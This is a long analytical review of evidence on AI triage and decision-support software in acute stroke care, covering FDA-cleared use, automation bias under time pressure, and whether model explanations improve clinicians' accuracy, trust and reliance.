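*Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software* pooled 12 studies with 15,595 patients and found that the time from arrival to groin puncture was half a standard deviation shorter with the software. Pooling reduces the influence of chance, but if most of the studies share a bias, the combined figure has it too. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe the earlier research on these alerts as mostly single-hospital before-and-after comparisons.

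Many of these studies also include only patients who had thrombectomy. They leave out patients whose clots the software missed and the team never treated, as well as patients for whom a false alert woke the team. A hospital could perform thrombectomies sooner while missing more patients who need one, and its door-to-puncture time would show only the improvement.

### Cleared use and actual use

Under 21 CFR 892.2080, the regulation for its device class, American triage software prioritizes scans and notifies clinicians but does not diagnose. The FDA wrote a warning letter in 2022 because information from real-world use suggested that some providers might not know this. The agency explained that the software leaves every scan in the radiologist's queue, and it warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. It updated the letter in July 2023 but did not change its recommendations.

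In the Mayo Clinic evaluation, the software included two triage modules as well as tools for scoring damage and analysing angiograms. Radiologists did not routinely use any of it, and it did not reorder their reading lists. The neurologists on call did use it, and they completed most of their consultations before a radiologist had formally read the scan. A neurologist can work safely this way if she looks at the angiogram herself. But if she takes the absence of an alert as a negative reading, she may decide not to transfer the patient before the radiologist's report arrives. The study did not record how often neurologists did either.

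In Houston, alerts went to clinicians across the stroke team as well as to radiologists. The device class allows these notifications, which probably account for the time savings. Some of the clinicians, such as nurses or emergency physicians, may not read angiograms themselves. They can use an alert to call someone, but not to tell whether an artery is blocked. The FDA's safeguard is that a radiologist eventually reads every scan, but in acute stroke that reading can come too late to change the treatment.

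The FDA's position governs products in the United States. The English audit recorded whether clinicians had used software to help them interpret the scan, which is closer to a second reading than to sorting a queue of scans, so findings from one country don't fully apply to the other.

### Overrides, ignored alerts and harms

These evaluations report some related figures, but none counts how often clinicians overrode a correct output, ignored a correct alert or followed a wrong one.

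In England, clinicians reviewed 46.4% of patients without the software after their hospitals had installed it, and nobody recorded why. Nagaratnam and colleagues suggest that some hospitals may have required a physician to send each scan manually, and that some clinicians may have been unfamiliar with the software or confident in their own reading. Some of these decisions may have been sensible, and others may have led to a missed diagnosis, but clinicians who never ran the software were not overriding it. *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care* mentions a study of 13,399 patients or scans in which clinicians used 94% of the scans that automated ASPECTS software had processed, though they may have looked at a score without accepting it.

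Fourteen of the 22 Mayo neurologists completed a survey, and eleven of them rated their trust in the software's accuracy at 4 out of 5. But in more than half of the answers about how often they agreed with individual outputs, they said they had not yet had enough cases to judge. In nearly all the other answers, they reported agreeing at least half the time, which is a weak standard for software that suggests whether an artery is blocked. Their trust therefore seems to have rested more on general impressions or the product's reputation than on experience of its mistakes.

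The number of alerts a team dismisses does not by itself show whether it relies on the software appropriately. In the earlier example of a small hospital, software with 90% sensitivity and specificity raises 180 alerts for every 1,000 scans, and half are correct. A team that dismisses 90 of them, a rate of 50%, might have rejected all 90 false alerts, which would be perfect reliance, or 45 false and 45 correct ones, which would be no better than chance. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need an expert reading of every scan, including the 820 that raised no alert, along with the clinician's view before she saw the output and a record of what the team did next. Hospitals could get the expert readings and the team's actions from records they already keep. The clinician's initial view is harder to collect because nobody stops to write it down during an emergency.

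Documented cases of harm are also missing. In its letter, the FDA warns of injury and death but gives no cases or numbers. It asks clinicians to report suspected problems through MedWatch, its reporting programme. Clinicians' reports are voluntary, while manufacturers and hospitals have legal reporting duties. A missed alert is unlikely to lead to a report. If the software does not flag a clot and the team finds it 40 minutes later, the record will show a slow transfer, which is common. To connect the delay to the software, somebody would have to check what it had reported and work out whether anyone had been waiting for an alert.

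## Does time pressure make clinicians defer to a model?

Hospital records rarely show whether a clinician followed a wrong output, but in an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong and can count how often people accept it. Most such experiments in medicine used mammograms or other non-emergency images, and few varied the time available. The ones that varied it suggest that people rely more on advice when they are short of time, but their results conflict on whether people also accept wrong advice more often.

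### How deference could arise on a stroke call

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, despite evidence that should have led to a different decision. In anchoring, a related bias, a person's later judgment shifts towards the first estimate she receives, even when she knows enough to judge for herself.

A resident covering a small hospital at three in the morning may get an alert on her phone before the angiogram loads, so she opens the scan expecting to find a clot. If she is unsure what she sees, she has to scroll through thin slices or wake a neuroradiologist while a nurse asks about blood pressure and the family waits. Accepting the alert is quicker, and she may doubt that her own reading is better. A neurologist advising by video has more experience but may have only compressed images and a colleague's account of the examination. *AI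 Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion*, a review of software that looks for these occlusions on plain CT, warns that automation bias may be particularly likely where non-experts read scans outside working hours.

If there is no alert to check, the resident may assume that the arteries are open and look at the angiogram less carefully, or leave it for the radiologist. Psychologists call it an omission error when someone misses a problem because the software did not flag it, and a commission error when someone acts on a wrong output.

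Researchers often measure anchoring by the weight of advice. If I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F her final estimate, then:

weight of advice = (F − I) ÷ (A − I)

A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Suppose a neurologist would score a scan 7 on ASPECTS, the software gives 3, and she records 5. The weight is (5 − 7) ÷ (3 − 7) = 0.5. If the patient is 82 and arrived ten hours after onset, recording 5 instead of 7 means the class 1 recommendation for thrombectomy no longer covers him. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stuck on Suggestions* that moving halfway is generally reasonable when the adviser is independent and well intentioned. It is a mistake if the neurologist could have seen that a tilted head had lowered the software's score.

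### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with a supposed AI system and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps determine the patient's next steps. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell steeply, even among very experienced readers.

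That fall in accuracy is the difference between readings with correct advice and readings with wrong advice, with no unaided readings for comparison. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy, so wrong ones may have lowered it by less than the full gap. Readers also saw more than the suggestion alone, since the display included a heat map, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

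*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to stroke. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall, on 20 scans of brain arteries. Each radiologist read every scan with and without commercial software, at least four weeks apart. When they used the software, they looked at its marks before the original images. Ten of the scans carried a false mark.

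| Readers' experience | Dratsch and colleagues: correct category, right advice | Correct category, wrong advice | Kim and colleagues: artery rated certainly clear, no AI | Artery rated certainly clear, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

Experience reduced the effect in both experiments, but only the very experienced readers of the brain scans were unaffected. There were only three of them, so the difference may be due to chance, or it may reflect the task. An expert can inspect the spot marked on an artery, whereas a BI-RADS category is a graded judgment that no single feature can confirm or refute. If the task explains the difference, an experienced neurologist should resist a false LVO alert more easily than a wrong ASPECTS, and a wrong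 core volume would be even harder to resist.

The software also raised the least experienced readers' sensitivity for real aneurysms from 69% to 100%, and readers at every level worked faster with it. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled by the legal risk to follow up a marked aneurysm even if they doubted it was there, so a clinician can defer to software without believing it.

Other studies have found smaller but substantial effects. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists in a Milan experiment followed deliberately wrong advice on mammograms in about a third of cases. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. Rosbach and colleagues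 cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision support systems raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgment by 26%.

### Missing what the software did not flag

The best evidence on omission errors also comes from breast screening. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers worked alone first, and with a commercial AI tool six weeks later. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed.

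According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers the tool missed fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% with the tool. Readers also fixed their gaze on these cases slightly less often and for slightly less time. These changes were small, so some readers probably looked at a cancer and judged it harmless because the tool had left it unmarked.

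On normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, however, specificity rose from 21% to 39% when readers used it. In one published example, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a normal mammogram when reading alone, but only two did so with the tool, which had given the suspicious areas scores of 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured them. These readers resisted the tool's false marks, but their sensitivity fell when it missed a cancer, and their long experience did not prevent this.

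The tool that van Leeuwen and colleagues evaluated missed half of the M2 clots. Suppose a reader working alone would find 80 of 100 M2 clots: 45 of the 50 that such software flags and 35 of the 50 that it misses. With the software, she finds all 50 flagged clots. If the lack of a flag lowers her detection of the other 50 from 70% to 40%, roughly the drop seen in mammography, she finds only 20 of those. Her total falls from 80 to 70, even though the software flagged five clots that she would have missed.

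Many of the readers in Kim and colleagues' study assumed that a commercial product must have been tuned for high sensitivity, and they worried little about missed aneurysms. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, a randomized trial with pharmacists who verified medicines on screen, also found overreliance on an opaque model, especially when the model failed to flag an error.

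### Experiments that varied the time

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with predictions from a real AI model, which also displayed example cells as an explanation. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The researchers counted a change as harmful when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one genetic test, but the second estimate was on the wrong side after the model made a wrong prediction.

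In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked members of the public to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by following written rules. An AI recommended a medicine with a one-line reason, and its recommendation was wrong or second-best on about 40% of the puzzles. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks. The second assigned 316 people to work with or without timers throughout. The puzzle rows below cover people who worked without AI or received the advice together with the question.

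| Measure | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology: correct estimates overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Pathology: average error in those cases | 19 points | 28 points |
| Pathology: reliance on advice, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Puzzles, first experiment: wrong or second-best advice followed | 51% | 56% |
| Puzzles, second experiment: wrong or second-best advice followed | 41% | 59% |
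| Puzzles, second experiment: average score with advice | 77% | 74% |
| Puzzles, second experiment: average score without AI | 66% | 51% |

Pathologists abandoned a correct estimate after wrong advice just as often with time pressure as without it. But this happened only 19 times in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a rise of a few percentage points. Some of these changes may also have had nothing to do with the advice, because an expert can give the same slide a different estimate two weeks later.

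The errors were larger under time pressure, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe automation bias. That finding is tentative because the size of the errors varied widely within each group of 19. The increase in reliance is better supported because it was statistically significant and draws on nearly all the estimates made with AI.

In the puzzle experiments, the effect of time pressure on how often people followed advice depended on the design. The first experiment found an increase small enough to be chance, but people who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it was removed, which made the timed and untimed conditions harder to compare. When each person worked under only one condition, time pressure raised the share of wrong or second-best advice that people followed by 18 percentage points. The increase was smaller, from 36% to 44%, among people who answered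 before they saw the advice.

The order in which people form a judgment and receive advice may explain why studies of time pressure conflict. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people always answered before receiving advice. Giving them less time to study the problem did not consistently increase reliance on the advice, and giving them less time to revise their answer usually reduced it. A person in a hurry may keep the judgment she already has. On a stroke call, that would favour the neurologist's own reading if she opened the angiogram first, and the software's output if the alert came first.

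Time pressure may also make clinicians less wary of advice that differs greatly from their own judgment. In the pathology study *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), the gap between the advice and an expert's own estimate had less influence on how much the expert relied on the advice when time was short. A neurologist who normally questions a software estimate of core volume that looks far too large might accept it when rushed.

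In the survey by Darla and colleagues, the share of clinicians who reported strong distrust of AI rose from 2% for stable patients to 12% for critically ill ones. But a clinician who distrusts an output may still follow it when she has no time to check it.

### Evidence from stroke scans

Reader studies with stroke software have mainly tested whether it improves accuracy overall. In *Using a Deep Learning-Based Decision Support System*, four clinicians read the plain CT scans of 477 patients, of whom 112 had an LVO, and reached a consensus. When they read the scans again with AI two weeks later, their sensitivity rose from 75.9% to 92.0% and their specificity from 83.0% to 92.6%. The software alone had a sensitivity of 88.4% and a specificity of 91.2%.

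The clinicians missed clots in 27 patients without the software and in 9 with it, while the software alone missed 13. With the software, they must therefore have found at least four clots that it had missed, so they did not accept every negative result. The totals do not show whether they also overlooked clots that they had found without the software. Four clinicians reaching a consensus are also more likely to catch a mistake than one resident working at night.

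No published experiment appears to have given stroke teams deliberately wrong outputs while varying the time they had. Results from other fields are probably a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Mammography and pathology experiments test readers on the image alone, while a stroke neurologist can compare an output with the patient's weakness and speech. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, the first report of the pathology experiment, that the lack of clinical background may have made participants less diligent than at work. Bedside information could therefore protect stroke patients from some wrong outputs.

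Other features of stroke care could make deference worse. A ten-second countdown only crudely imitates a stroke call, when a neurologist is also speaking to a family, a pharmacist and another hospital. According to Rosbach and colleagues, human-factors research links automation bias mainly to such multitasking. Greater experience also reduced reliance in their experiment, but the person on call at night may have little experience.

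### When deferring is the right choice

Relying more on software under pressure is a mistake only if the clinician would have done better otherwise. In the second puzzle experiment, people working alone under time pressure scored 51%, while someone who copied every recommendation would have scored about 70%. People who received advice scored 74%, even though they followed more of its mistakes. Under time pressure, the pathologists' average error was 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone and 12.2 with AI. In *The PERFORM Study*, which used test scenarios in obstetrics and gynaecology, time limits reduced residents' accuracy from 73% to 50% and that of language models from 77% to 68%. If haste reduces a clinician's accuracy more than the software's, she has good reason to give the software more weight when hurried.

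Clinicians can also err by rejecting good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The pathologists, too, rarely abandoned their own judgment. They switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold in 67 of 560 estimates, and 29 of those switches corrected a mistake.

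RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports that Gommers, a mammography researcher, argues the risk from wrong suggestions is relatively low because several studies have found AI as accurate as radiologists. In stroke, whether that argument holds depends on the clinician and the artery. Andersson's study found no clear difference between the software and routine radiology reports, but a resident with little experience of angiograms probably has more to gain from deferring to the software than a neuroradiologist does.

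Because delay harms stroke patients, there is a stronger case for acting on an alert before anyone has checked it. Suppose half of a small hospital's alerts are correct, and calling the thrombectomy centre immediately saves five minutes. At 5.5 days of healthy life per minute, a patient with a real clot gains about 27 days from earlier treatment. That averages roughly 14 days per alert, assuming every real clot is treated. A false alert wakes people unnecessarily, but they can stand down once someone has read the angiogram. A specialist still has to confirm the clot before the procedure.

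The risk of delaying treatment does not justify trusting the model when it raises no alert. If nobody is preparing a thrombectomy, reading the angiogram cannot postpone one and takes only the clinician's time. The same applies to an output that would lead the team to refuse treatment, because without a check the patient would not have the procedure at all.

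## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Advocates of explanations hope they will help clinicians tell good outputs from bad ones. For example, a clinician could dismiss an alert about an artery if she saw that a metal artefact had triggered it, or act sooner if the trigger was missing contrast. Researchers test this idea by comparing clinicians' decisions when they see a model's result with and without an explanation. Most of these experiments have used chest X-rays, skin lesions, ultrasound images or written case descriptions. In the experiment closest to stroke, neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans, so conclusions about stroke teams have to be inferred from other fields.

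### Measuring trust, reliance and accuracy

An explanation can change a clinician's trust in the software, her reliance on it and the accuracy of her decisions, and it may change one without the others. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and accuracy against a known right answer. They measure reliance by how often clinicians agree with the model, or by the weight of advice, which is 0 if a clinician ignores the model's estimate and 1 if she adopts it.

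The weight is the same whether the model's estimate was excellent or terrible. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, therefore proposed a measure that takes the correct answer into account. Let I be the clinician's first estimate, A the model's advice, F her final estimate and T the truth:

- She relied on the model if |F − A| < |I − A|.
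- The model was better than she was if |A − T| < |I − T|.

A clinician over-relies on a model if she relies on it when it is no better than she is, and under-relies if she ignores one that is better. Otherwise, her reliance is appropriate.

Suppose a neurologist first scores a scan 8 on ASPECTS, the software gives 5, and she settles on 7. If an expert panel's score is 6, the software was closer than her first score, so her reliance was appropriate. If the panel's score is 7, the software was further off, and the measure classes her move as over-reliance even though her final score is exactly right. Nicolson and colleagues intended this because they wanted to judge whether moving towards the software's score was justified, not whether it turned out well. The measure has to be used alongside accuracy, since neither can replace the other.

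### Accuracy with and without an explanation

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare clinicians who see the model's result and its explanation with clinicians who see only the result. Comparing the first group with clinicians working alone would measure the combined effect of the result and the explanation.

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images of the head. Participants worked alone, then with an AI model's estimate, then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation used prototypes, which were matching parts of earlier ultrasound images. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023) used the same three steps with 116 clinicians distinguishing melanomas from harmless moles. Its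 explanations named the suspicious features and outlined them on the image.

A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, with an AI prediction, and with the prediction plus a heat map.

| Task | Alone | With the model's result | With result and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
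| Fetal age, average error (Nicolson and colleagues) | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Melanoma or mole, balanced accuracy (Chanda and colleagues) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Brain MRI, accuracy of neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

In all three experiments, most of the improvement came from the model's result, and any further gain from the explanation was too small to distinguish from chance. All three showed the explanation last, after participants had practiced the task, so practice would tend to inflate its apparent benefit. The experiments cannot exclude a benefit of a point or two, and the fetal-age study, with only ten participants, could have missed a larger one.

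*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) found that more detailed explanations did not consistently increase trust or diagnostic accuracy. In the study, 28 clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first without AI. They then received the model's classification, then its probabilities, then the location of the tumour, and finally the location with high- and low-confidence areas.

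The strongest result in favour of explanation comes from an experiment on written explanations from language models. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no help. The other three groups received output from GPT-4, an older language model, as either a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

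Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Seeing a list of five diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy over working alone.

Part of the 7.2 points may come from better advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 75% when it gave the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. The step-by-step group stayed ahead after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when they kept only cases in which all the formats were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored 94% with the reasoning and 90% with the diagnosis alone, a difference that could be due to chance. This second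 test discards the cases in which the format mattered most, as they point out, so it probably understates the effect. The finding is promising but needs repeating with identical advice in every group.

### When the model is wrong

Explanations are most valuable when they expose a model's mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether they do this by giving clinicians a deliberately biased model. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the descriptions came with a model's predictions. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations with these predictions and 231 did not.

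Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided baseline when a standard model gave them predictions with explanations. That gain includes the effect of the predictions themselves, so it is not the benefit of the explanations alone. Accuracy fell 11.3 points when a biased model supplied the predictions, and explanations did not make up for the loss.

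The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this would have had good reason to reject the prediction. The participants may not have realized these features were irrelevant, or may have paid little attention to the images. An explanation that accurately reveals a fault protects patients only if the clinician recognizes the fault.

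Explanations can also lead people to accept an AI's mistakes. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each reviewed 80 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was present. About 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was clinically true.

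Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right suggestions from wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, participants with written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. The worst cases were wrong suggestions with largely true explanations. In those cases, participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.

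Kayser and colleagues sort explanations by whether the AI's advice is right and whether the explanation is true, which gives four combinations. All four could arise in stroke care, for instance with a hypothetical large vessel occlusion (LVO) alert that includes a written reason.

| | Explanation largely true | Explanation largely false |
|---|---|---|
| Alert right | The text places the blockage at the point in M1 where contrast stops. | There is an M1 clot, but the text describes the opposite side of the brain. |
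| Alert wrong | The text describes weak contrast in M1, which is real but comes from an old narrowing. | The text describes a blockage in an artery that plainly fills. |

The explanation pushes the neurologist towards the right decision in the top-left and bottom-right cells, and towards the wrong one in the other two. The bottom-left cell is especially risky because she can check the text against the scan and find it accurate. After checking that contrast is weak, she may feel that she has also confirmed the clot.

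When the explanation and the advice were both correct or both wrong, a heat map and text together made participants 6.3 points more accurate than no explanation. When only one was correct, heat maps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points. In practice, a hospital would get the overall average, because it cannot choose to receive only explanations that match the advice in this way.

In the language-model experiment, step-by-step reasoning did little to protect radiologists from errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with the reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but these two figures don't support that claim. Giving radiologists a list of possible diagnoses did harm. They adopted the wrong diagnosis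 at the top of the list in 80% of such cases, although doctors use these lists to avoid settling on one answer too soon.

### Trust and reliance can rise without better decisions

In several experiments, clinicians liked explanations, trusted them or followed them more, but did not make better decisions. Chanda's participants trusted the system more and were more confident in their own diagnoses when it explained its outputs, but their accuracy barely changed. They also agreed with the system slightly more often with explanations, in 79.5% of cases compared with 77.1% without. Their agreement with its mistakes rose from 63% to 67.9%, though this increase could be due to chance.

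Kayser's participants liked written explanations best and heat maps least. They guessed that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier produced all the suggestions. They were also most likely to accept wrong advice when it came with a written explanation.

An experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025 used the weight of advice to measure how explanations change reliance on a model. Senior doctors, fellows and residents received the model's result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, or the result with the chart and a written clinical interpretation. A SHAP chart shows how much each of the patient's characteristics contributed to the prediction.

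| Clinicians | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, weight of advice | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows, weight of advice | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents, weight of advice | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Emergency departments, weight of advice | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Surgical departments, weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| All clinicians, usability score out of 100 | 60 | 69 | 73 |

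Faculty moved about a third of the way to the model's estimate when they saw only the result, and almost three-quarters of the way when they also saw a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation. Trust and satisfaction scores rose in the same order. The increases for fellows and for surgical departments could be due to chance. The weight of advice does not measure whether the advice was right, so these figures show only that a SHAP chart with a clinical interpretation is persuasive. A hospital would also want to know whether clinicians moved further towards good estimates than towards bad ones.

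Prototype explanations did not significantly change how much sonographers relied on an algorithm's estimates in Nicolson's experiment. Their average weight of advice was 0.65 with the estimate alone and 0.71 with the explanation, and appropriate reliance went from 65.8% to 69.2%. Trust scores fell slightly, also not significantly, while participants' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly. After the study, they were less comfortable with the idea of using such algorithms in their own practice than before.

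### The same explanation, different clinicians

Individual results varied widely. Six of Nicolson's ten participants became more accurate with the explanations and four became less accurate, with changes ranging from a 7.1-day reduction in average error to a 4.6-day increase. One sonographer agreed with the model on 49% of the images when she saw only its estimate, and on 98% when she also saw the explanations. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. One participant wrote that the explanations had made them lose interest in the algorithm, so they stopped revealing its predictions.

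Nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, including age, clinical experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit. Participants who later said the explanations had helped were generally the ones who had improved. But Nicolson and colleagues mention an earlier study of prescribing in which clinicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not match its influence on them, so a hospital should not rely on its staff to judge whether explanations help them.

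Other experiments had conflicting results on whether more expert clinicians gain more from explanations. Among Chanda's clinicians, those with more experience of examining skin lesions through a dermatoscope tended to gain more, but the correlation was weak. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) summarizes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues with 117 internal and emergency medicine doctors and 106 radiologists. Marks on chest X-rays improved the diagnoses of the internal and emergency medicine doctors but not those of the radiologists. The results may differ because a mark directs a general doctor to the right spot, whereas a named skin feature is useful only to someone who already knows what it looks like.

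A skin disease experiment published in August 2026 compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. The physicians were much better at resisting wrong advice. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that they performed best when they saw the prediction with no explanation. Participants relied on the AI more if they saw an explanation before forming their own view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* notes that medical training did not entirely remove the effect of a fluent explanation.

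### What the reviews add

Rosenbacke and colleagues found ten studies among 778 articles that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Five reported that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on the form of the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

The five positive studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests. One surveyed 295 Taiwanese physicians on whether they would be more inclined to use AI that explained itself, and another surveyed 86 British radiographers about their perceptions. A third included ten physicians, and a fourth did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. Answers like these show what clinicians expect of explanations, and they match the favourable attitudes in the surveys of Darla and others, but they do not establish that anyone made a better decision.

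*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers a much larger set of 82 studies in which people judged explanations from working AI models. From the 274 health papers in their final check, the reviewers excluded 84 that had no user study and 39 that did not evaluate the explanation. They wanted to improve how researchers test explanations, so the review gives guidelines rather than a pooled estimate of how explanations affect decisions. They found that researchers use different definitions and measures, which makes even studies of the same type of explanation hard to combine.

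Good evidence is also scarce in imaging, the field closest to stroke software. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. These eight include the neurosurgeons' experiment, in which the heat map had no significant added effect, and a comparison of explanation types whose 118 participants were not experts.

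### Why an explanation can fail

Clinicians can find the explanation for a wrong answer convincing because they judge it by whether it fits what they already know, as the intensive care staff in Rahman's interviews did. Chanda and colleagues describe how this happens with heat maps. If the highlighted area contains a suspicious feature, the dermatologist assumes that the network responded to that feature, and so treats a reason she supplied herself as support from the model.

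Time and effort are a second obstacle. Kayser's participants took an average of 36 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, 40 with a heat map and 43 with text. Nicolson's participants took 17 seconds per image without an explanation and 20 with one, a difference that could be chance. The extra time is small, but clinicians often avoid it anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews in which Naiseh and colleagues found that some physicians and pharmacists in cancer care skipped explanations they considered slow, complicated or redundant. Others read them only to confirm what they had already decided.

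Unfamiliar formats add to the effort of interpreting explanations. Sonographers normally work out a fetus's age by measuring its head and consulting a growth chart, and none of Nicolson's participants had used heat maps to analyse images before. Several complained that the highlighted training image was unrelated to the one they were assessing. One said that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation they needed.

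This participant wanted evidence of accuracy, but the prototypes provided other information. Many explanations have this problem. A clinician looking at a SHAP chart, for example, usually wants to know whether the prediction is right for the patient and what to do about it. Cardiovascular staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* mostly liked SHAP charts, but some needed help reading them, and some wanted normal ranges beside each value to help them interpret the patient's results.

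In stroke, an explanation of a patient's prognosis could seriously mislead a clinician who is deciding on treatment. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a 16% chance of living independently after three months, and its chart shows her severe deficit as the main contributor to the low prediction. A neurologist deciding whether to recommend thrombectomy needs to know the patient's chances with and without the procedure. A severe deficit can lower both and still leave a worthwhile difference between them. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake the associations in an explanation for causes, so the neurologist could easily read the chart as a reason not to treat.

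### When explanations have helped

The favourable results share some features. In Gaube's experiment, the explanation was a mark on the X-ray, and it helped doctors who knew enough to interpret the marked spot but were not specialists in reading the image. In Kayser's experiment, text and a heat map worked best together when the explanation and the suggestion were both correct or both faulty, because participants could compare a claim with a location. The radiologists who benefited from GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning averaged almost 14 years of medical experience and could check each step against their own knowledge.

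In each case, the explanation gave a competent reader something specific to verify. The SHAP charts and the fluent skin disease explanations may instead have given readers a reason to feel confident.

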